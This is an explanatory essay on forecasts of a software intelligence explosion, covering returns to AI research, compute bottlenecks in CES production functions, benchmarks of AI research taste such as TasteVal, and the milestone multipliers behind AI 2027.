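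Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

Better data is the other confounder. Labs now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with AI and train smaller models on the output of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this last way, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This counts as a huge efficiency gain because the usual accounting excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

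Companies also pay outside firms large sums for data. If that spending drives progress and nobody counts it as research effort, estimates of r will be too high. But automated researchers might be able to produce good data themselves, in which case a software intelligence explosion could happen mostly through better data.

After weighing the faster rate of progress against the dependence on scale, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than Ho did before, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

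### Who counts as a researcher?

The measures of research effort may be worse than the measures of efficiency. In the vision estimate, the number of authors doubled every 13 months, which is about 600-fold growth in ten years. Deep learning was a tiny field in 2012, so the count started from almost nothing. Many of the new authors presumably came from neighboring fields, where they had already been doing useful work. A count that included those fields would have grown more slowly. If it had doubled every 26 months, r would have been 2.9.

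The same problem affects language models. Their residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only language papers misses that research, and counting only OpenAI's staff misses all academic work. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would probably raise r, because effort there has grown more slowly than in companies. But outside ideas may be worth less to a frontier lab if nobody knows whether they work at its scale.

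More years of the same data might not help much to separate λ from β. In the US economy, research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of figures are about as useful for this as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as economists had measured it, had no effect on productivity. For computer vision, their 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. Research effort may also be a result of progress as well as a cause, since people move into fields that are going well.

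A good historical estimate of r might also fail to hold after automation. In Forethought's scenario, research labor jumps 900-fold, and no field has a record of a comparable increase. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which argues that even after full automation, the difficulty of dividing and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could cap progress.

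### Measuring the returns directly

Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments that would give better evidence. The most direct would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. This would show how much a shortage of chips slows research. They also proposed controlled tests to measure how much progress comes from data, and to check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones.

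Nobody appears to have published the randomized trial. In February 2026 Ho was still suggesting that someone study how software progress changes when researchers run short of compute. Gundlach and colleagues have done a small version of the scaling tests, but according to Ho they had too little compute. A proper version would need training runs at frontier scale, which only a few companies can afford.

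Another source of evidence is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) recommended such contests in April because they leave a long public record of progress and effort. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the fall in training time came from needing less computation, so the record times are a fair measure of software efficiency.

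In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to estimate the returns to human labor. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. An AI model that estimated the effort behind each contribution gave a similar figure. Surprisingly, neither the effort per contribution nor the average gain seems to have changed much since January 2025.

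Taken literally, this means that ideas for the speedrun are not getting harder to find, so β would be close to zero and r far above 1. This probably overstates the returns. Contributors can borrow ideas from research whose hours nobody counted, and some have had help from AI. The model is also tiny by frontier standards, so testing an idea takes very little compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. This approach avoids counting researchers. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. The speedups engineers have reported since coding agents launched suggest about 9%, and the figure seems to be rising. This estimate depends on how accurately engineers judge their own speedup, a weakness that paper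 counts don't have.

Much of the missing data already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, Ryan Greenblatt also wanted Epoch AI to study language models directly, using data from the companies as well as public sources.

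## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

A company that automated its research could add a huge number of AI researchers quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run enough AI to do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. But new data centers take years to build, so those researchers would have to share roughly the same amount of computing power for experiments as the company had before.

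Forethought's disagreement with Ho and Whitfill over r is mostly about how much this shortage matters. To work out its effect, researchers in this debate use two production functions, which are formulas for how much research a company gets from given amounts of labor and compute.

### Cobb-Douglas and CES

Let L be research labor, K experiment compute and F the resulting amount of research. The Cobb-Douglas function is

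F = K^α × L^(1−α)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in compute raises F by about α%, and a 1% increase in labor raises it by about (1 − α)%. With equal weights and fixed compute, 100 times as much labor produces 10 times as much research, and 10,000 times as much labor produces 100 times as much. Extra labor always helps, but each additional unit helps less. Ryan Greenblatt's rule that research speed scales with labor uplift to the power 0.55 has this form.

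The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ sets how easily labor and compute replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). Labor and compute are substitutes if ρ is above zero (σ above 1) and complements if ρ is below zero (σ below 1). As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

When researchers and compute are complements, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on F. If K stays at 1 while L grows, L^ρ shrinks toward zero because ρ is negative. Only the compute term remains, so F can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, this ceiling is (1/2)^(−5), or 32. If the pace of software progress is proportional to F, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make it at most 32 times as fast.

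| Labor multiplied by | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 10× | 3.8× | 2.0× |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000× | 24× | 4.0× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32× | 4× | 2× |

Progress would stop accelerating well before it reached the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, 1% more labor initially produces 0.5% more research, but only 0.39% more after labor has grown tenfold and 0.2% more after it has grown a thousandfold. Software progress therefore keeps accelerating only if r is above 2 at the start, 2.6 after the tenfold increase and 5 after the thousandfold one.

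Whitfill and Wu work out when acceleration could continue without limit. If labor and compute are substitutes, r only has to be above 1, while under Cobb-Douglas, r multiplied by labor's weight has to be above 1. If labor and compute are complements, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

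### Can factories tell us about AI labs?

Researchers at Epoch AI used the CES function to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they turned to estimates from other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch's researchers concluded that, at this value, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

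Tom Davidson quotes their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and calculates that, with equal weights, the ceiling would be about six times today's pace. Davidson was unsure where the "less than tenfold" claim came from, but the shrinking effect of additional labor is enough to produce it. At ρ = −0.4, once labor has grown tenfold, acceleration requires an r of about 3.5, far above most estimates.

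Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100. But Davidson doubts that any of these estimates apply to AI research.

Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two, but in an intelligence explosion it would change by a factor of thousands or more. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. These are good reasons to distrust the calculated ceilings, but the true limit could be lower or higher.

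Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce gains little until it has more machines, but over the years firms find ways of working that suit what they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganize research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic where the reorganization needs testing, because the tests would have to run on the same scarce chips.

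Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. A researcher with better research taste may need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion.

Davidson puts the most weight on how plausible the ceilings are and on the many ways of improving AI. Researchers with unlimited time could optimize every part of the software, run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. If a shortage of compute held up one way of improving AI, researchers could also switch to another. Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

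This is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Davidson accepts that a skeptic could believe the ceiling is low. The guess also depends on the equal weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

In the table above, 1,000 times as much labor makes research 32 times as fast when ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast when ρ is −0.2. This seems to conflict with Forethought's claim that values in this range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. A tenfold speedup would still be enormous, so Davidson's broader point holds. Limited compute may allow a large initial speedup but still prevent the long acceleration that would otherwise have followed.

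Overall, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI leans toward strong compute bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome a 15% chance, which falls within Davidson's range. So the two sides are closer on the probability of an extreme explosion than you might expect from their arguments about ρ.

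### The record since AlexNet

Greenblatt objected to the CES argument on historical grounds. The compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of around 100 million between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep learning boom, and 2025. Greenblatt estimated that the number of people working on frontier AI grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and by less after adjusting for quality and duplicated effort.

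If labor and compute were strong complements, such lopsided growth should have left labs with far more compute than they could use. Suppose that each had a weight of 50% in 2012, and that compute has since grown 100,000 times as much as labor. At ρ = −0.4, compute's weight would have fallen to about 1%, and a lab trying to get the most research for its money would spend about 1% of its research budget on chips. Even at ρ = −0.2, it would spend about 9%. In 2024, however, OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries.

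One could defend the CES function by assuming that people were useless in 2012 because they had so little compute, or that better tools have since made each researcher vastly more productive, but neither seems likely on the scale required. Davidson accepted the objection and moved further toward values of ρ above −0.2.

But the objection is much weaker if research depends on how many large experiments a lab can run, because frontier training runs have also grown enormously. If an experiment must use at least 1% as much compute as the frontier run to be informative, Davidson guesses that the number a lab can run has stayed about the same over the past decade, or fallen slightly, while effective labor has grown perhaps tenfold. With a change that small, even ρ = −0.4 would leave both people and chips valuable, as they are today.

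Davidson also uses this history to argue against the skeptics. If software progress required large experiments, it should have slowed as they became scarcer, but it didn't. This is good evidence against perfect complements, where extra labor adds nothing without more experiments. It is weaker evidence against moderate complements, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time. Some of the measured progress also came from larger training runs, which could have hidden a slowdown in finding new ideas.

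Greenblatt also imagined a company that has all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would presumably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be a strange coincidence if researchers' speed and skill mattered that much up to the level of OpenAI's current staff but no further.

Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against a bottleneck in large experiments, but saw a possible reply. The slow company would have more compute than it could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more, which suggests that compute already limits their research to some degree. Another tenfold improvement in labor could therefore help less than the last one did.

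### What four labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from data on AI companies. They collected data on four: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek (2023–2024).

They used a standard method from economics, which infers σ from how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants the most research for its money will respond by using more compute per researcher, and will do so more strongly the more easily compute can replace labor. In symbols, with w for wages and p for the price of compute,

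ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per researcher and divides its budget between chips and researchers as before. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about three times as much and spends a smaller share of its budget on chips.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Compute per researcher had risen far more than price changes alone would explain if σ were 1.

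Their alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its frontier model:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment one thousandth the size of the frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000.

This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

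The results point in opposite directions because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Frontier models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. If researchers could easily replace experiments, labs should have shifted spending toward researchers. Instead, labs bought the extra compute needed to keep experimenting at the frontier. In the model, this implies that experiments are hard to replace.

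Whitfill and Wu then varied the data and methods:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 0.89, is below 1 rather than above it. With equal weights on researchers and compute, it implies that adding researchers alone could raise the pace of research to at most roughly 300 times its current level. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is also compatible with an elasticity of 1 (Cobb-Douglas), which implies no ceiling.

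The baseline model may also overestimate σ because of how it measures the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu used the rental price of chips, adjusted for how many calculations they perform. If better algorithms also let researchers run the same experiment with fewer calculations, the price of an experiment fell faster than this adjusted price. The same rise in compute per researcher would then be a response to a larger price change, so the true σ would be lower than 2.58.

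The frontier model has a more serious problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level for every lab in every year, so the data cannot show how labs changed that number when the price of an experiment changed. Training compute is also on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the model appears to fit the data almost perfectly. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

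Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. If final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, research compute was about nine times training compute rather than a third of it. An error of this size wouldn't bias σ if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it was.

The other data are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and there are fewer than thirty yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. They note that the baseline has better data, but that if it were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ. The change suggests the baseline may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the alternative is right.

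Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper and cite no newer estimate. They suggest that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute. Using AI labor instead of human labor would make this experiment cheaper and could allow it to test much larger increases in labor, since a lab can give a team 100 times as many AI agents but not 100 times as many people.

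A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect little from either alone but a lot from both together, labor and compute are strong complements. Their answers would be opinions and would cover only a doubling.

### How labs could get more from the same chips

The ceiling in the CES function is proportional to the number of useful experiments. If a lab can learn as much from a tenth of the compute, it effectively has ten times as many chips, and a ceiling of 32 rises to 320.

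Early stopping is the simplest way to save compute. Suppose 100 experiments each need the same amount of compute, 80 of them fail, and AI researchers can recognize the failures after a tenth of each run. Stopping those runs early cuts the total compute to 28% of the original amount, so a lab can run about 3.6 times as many experiments with the same compute. AI could also check the code more carefully before a run, use one comparison to answer several questions, or drop weak ideas without testing them.

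Such savings eventually run out, because early stopping can't save the compute that successful experiments use. Once labs have made these improvements, new ideas still become harder to find, and progress slows again unless labs get more chips.

Extrapolation from small models could go further. Researchers already train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with size, and use the curve to predict how a much larger model will do. Chan and colleagues see this as a reason to think experiments might not have to grow in step with frontier models. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, a fixed advantage from extrapolation raises the pace of progress without changing the conditions for an explosion. For unlimited acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

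More efficient software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, neither input becomes a bottleneck. Progress then accelerates as long as r is above 1, however low σ is.

This works only if the experiments remain useful at a fixed level of capability. If a lab uses each gain to train a more capable model, its frontier experiments will need just as much compute as before. It could instead stop improving its frontier model for a while and use the gains to train and run that model with less compute. At first, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly but their ability would not, and the lab could later use them to build a smarter model.

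AI researchers also need chips to run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab with more AI labor than it can use could move some of those chips back to experiments. That would be a one-time gain, because the lab would eventually run out of chips to move.

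### When small experiments mislead

Small experiments are useful only if their results hold for large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Ho reports for Epoch AI. A lab can identify these innovations with larger tests, but each test uses compute that could go to other work. If AI researchers produce a thousand times as many promising ideas, the lab will need a much better way to choose which ones to test at large scale.

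Ideas that fail in small models but work in large ones are harder to deal with, because a lab may drop them without learning that they work at larger scale. Ho gives two likely examples: training on human feedback, and training models to reason at length before answering. Both would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers could have had these ideas earlier, but they needed large models to see whether they worked.

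Josephson regards this as a crux of the debate. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could spend most of their time refining ideas they cannot test. Still, if the number of chips stopped growing, frontier training runs would soon have to stop growing too. The gap between a small experiment and a frontier run, which has widened for most of the past decade, would then stop widening.

Better data, including the simulated tasks that models practice on, may get around this problem, though Ho notes that it too could help large models more than small ones.

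The Cobb-Douglas and CES functions also assume that doubling labor and compute together doubles the amount of research. This need not be true, because two identical research teams may make the same discovery twice, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

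## What is research taste, and can AI acquire it?

Forecasters measure research taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A lab that cannot get more chips can still run better experiments on the chips it has if its researchers have good taste. Coding speed is a separate skill that determines how soon an experiment is ready to run.

Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to an improvement. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, finished code will pile up waiting for chips, and the lab will still make five improvements. If its researchers choose better, so that ten experiments in 100 work, it will make ten improvements, as if it had twice as many chips. (Faster coding would help more at a lab whose chips sat idle while engineers finished their code.)

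*TastyBench*, an early attempt to test AI for research taste, therefore calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier". In the CES formula, faster coding increases L, while better taste acts like an increase in K and so raises the limit on progress.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's coding ability and research taste separately in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, further gains in coding matter less as experiment compute becomes scarce, so the later part of takeoff depends mostly on taste.

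The model describes taste with two numbers. The first, M, is how many times more value the best researcher at a leading company gets from each experiment than the median researcher does. The model puts the best researcher about three standard deviations above the median. For a person or an AI that is s standard deviations above the median,

taste = M^(s/3)

With M at 4, a researcher one standard deviation above the median gets about 1.6 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The other number, the slope, is how many standard deviations AI gains from a year of progress at the current rate. At a slope of 3, that much progress would take AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's.

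The table shows the median estimates that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave in August. The last column follows from the formula.

| Forecaster | Best researcher relative to median (M) | Slope | Growth in AI taste per year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.5× |
| Lifland, after the update | 4 | 2.3 | 2.9× |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 3.7× |
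| Kokotajlo | about 4 | 3 | 4× |

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. For M and the shape of the formula, the project can point to a survey with 12 respondents, whose answers fit an exponential reasonably well within the human range. Nobody knows whether it holds further up, where an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 64 times the median researcher's taste. (The model does eventually limit taste.)

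The project estimated the slope from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures, which helps only if taste improves in a similar way. Lifland raised both numbers in August after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which was testing taste directly. The same results influenced Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo's slope estimate was already higher and did not change.

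The slope matters so much because improvements in taste can compound. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same chips, and that progress produces an AI with still better taste. New ideas also become harder to find, but if taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips or coding ability. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. It happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's original estimates, but in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste as a separate skill, so it does not forecast the speed of takeoff.

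### AI against 24 experts

In P-Zero's early results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with easily checked answers. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) published the full evaluation, *TasteVal*, in October.

The test consists of eight research problems, in areas such as filtering training data and making models resist hostile prompts, which are kept secret so that no model can train on them. A sample problem, which is not part of the test, is to choose 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages from a pool of about 5 billion. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts new text.

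To keep coding ability from affecting the outcome, the AI or person taking the test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, and none were allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt.

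The main measure of taste is the ratio of the expert's computing time to the model's for reaching the same score. If the expert needs all 40 hours and a model needs 20, the ratio is 2, meaning the model has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ratio of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

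The frontier models' ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's score, since results on different problems often differ by orders of magnitude.

The ratio of 2.3 compares computing times, not the quality of results. When measured by final score alone, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no significant acceleration. Scores usually improve slowly late in an attempt, so an only slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Forecasting models need the ratio, but it makes recent progress look more dramatic than the final scores do.

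The transcripts also show that people were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated a run to check for this variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for original ideas. An AI classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. But the experts' submissions contained no new major components either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard one, and 8% changed a known component. The test may be too short for anyone to invent much.

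Thinking longer may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working between experiments, it searched the literature more widely and wrote down predictions before seeing the results. It then needed about 1.4 times less computing time, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the 1.4 figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the effect is real, a lab could replace some of its experiments with AI thinking time, the kind of substitution that skeptics of fast takeoff doubt.

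On TasteVal, taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under Kokotajlo's August estimates. Putting the faster rate into the AI Futures Model raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that frontier research rewards the same skill as TasteVal's problems do, and that the parts of taste they didn't test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast.

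The AI Futures Project's own estimate for current AI is more modest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. In the median simulation, AI's research taste in September 2026 equalled a median researcher's.

### Judging ideas without a score

AI does much worse when there is no score to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters were confident and the gap in ratings was large. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the raters' preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5, which matched the experts in P-Zero's early results, did little better than guessing.

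With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would work.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how many of the ideas in 2026 papers appeared among them. The proposals matched the papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. Generating more proposals hardly helped. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that AI ideas cover a much narrower range than human ones.

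Matching other people's ideas is a questionable measure of taste, though. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most human ideas but got the worst reviews. The reviews are better evidence. Eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored close to the papers on presentation (58 out of 100 against 63) but far lower on expected success (50 against 71). Most of the six models were small or cheap, so frontier models might do better.

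Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI can find the right problems but struggles to turn them into workable approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the opposite in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Differences in the models and fields studied may explain the disagreement. TasteVal partly supports Hall and Myers's finding, since frontier models did well at designing experiments for problems that someone else had chosen.

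### Can AI learn taste for large experiments?

Skeptics argue that the most valuable judgments in AI research are about large, slow experiments with ambiguous results, and there are too few of these to learn from. A frontier training run combines many changes, so it is hard to tell from the outcome whether any one of them was a good idea. AI companies train models by letting them attempt a task many times and scoring each attempt. They can't do this for decisions that take months and a large share of a company's chips to test.

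Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones in training a model to judge research ideas, since the model might learn to reject ideas that only work at scale, such as long reasoning. Experts cannot easily score the ideas either. In TASTE, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals.

Biomedicine has a similar problem. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts it with mathematics and program search, where AI can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no time or money. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and often only partly answer the question. AI research includes both kinds of work, but TasteVal mostly covers the kind that is quick to check, with scoring that typically takes less than ten minutes.

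Others reply that AI can learn taste from experiments people have already run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) argues that people build research intuition slowly through experience, whereas a language model can read huge numbers of papers and look for patterns that people miss. The shortage of examples also affects human researchers, who have seen few frontier runs themselves. A company could train a model on the records of all its experiments, including failures it never published.

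Some evidence suggests that this kind of training works. On one test of predicting which of two research ideas would do better, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20% to 77%, while GPT-5 scored 61% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a small model trained on the ratings beat those models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

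Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that nothing will change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Progress has been steady and shows no sign of the three-month doubling. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, but progress could be faster if companies start training models for prediction.

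The main uncertainty is whether taste learned on small, easily scored experiments transfers to large, ambiguous ones. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a mild test of this by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems, so that models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version. But Opus 5's ratio was eight times Opus 4.5's with the scoring visible and about nine times with it hidden, so the improvement between the two models did not depend on seeing the score. These experiments still fit into 40 hours on one chip, and no published test covers anything close to a frontier training run.

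## Which numbers do fast-takeoff scenarios assume?

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI takes over coding in March 2027 and is superintelligent by December. Technical supplements give the numbers behind the story. The project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025 and has kept revising the new one.

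### From coder to superintelligence in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide takeoff into the steps between four milestones:

- A superhuman coder (SC) matches a company's best human coder at the coding involved in AI research. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast as that coder.
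- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one, on a logarithmic scale.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Each milestone has a multiplier, which is the speed of software progress compared with what the company's people would achieve without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how long people alone would need to reach the next milestone, with no additional chips.

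| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5× | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25× | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250× | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000× | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The 19 years of work between SAR and SIAR take less than four months, because the multiplier climbs from 25× to 250× along the way. At a constant 25×, they would take nine months. The following 95 years of work take about two months in the median simulation. (The forecast dates are five months apart because some simulations spend decades in one stage, and the medians of separate stages don't sum to the median of the total.) In all, AI does more than a century's worth of human research in about a year.

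The 80% interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to 1 million years, and the interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Where the multipliers came from

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but people would still choose the experiments and wait for the results. To estimate the overall speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied several guesses. Fast coding would let a company use all its chips for its most valuable project for a while (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of the coder would share blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. The product is 5.8, and they settled on 5.

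The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and used two other methods.

One estimate, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, starts with automated researchers who work 30 times as fast but have the same chips, so they get a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time. Using small informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would cut the researchers' pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, reducing the speedup from 30 to about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halved it for lost diversity, which gave a final speedup of 26.

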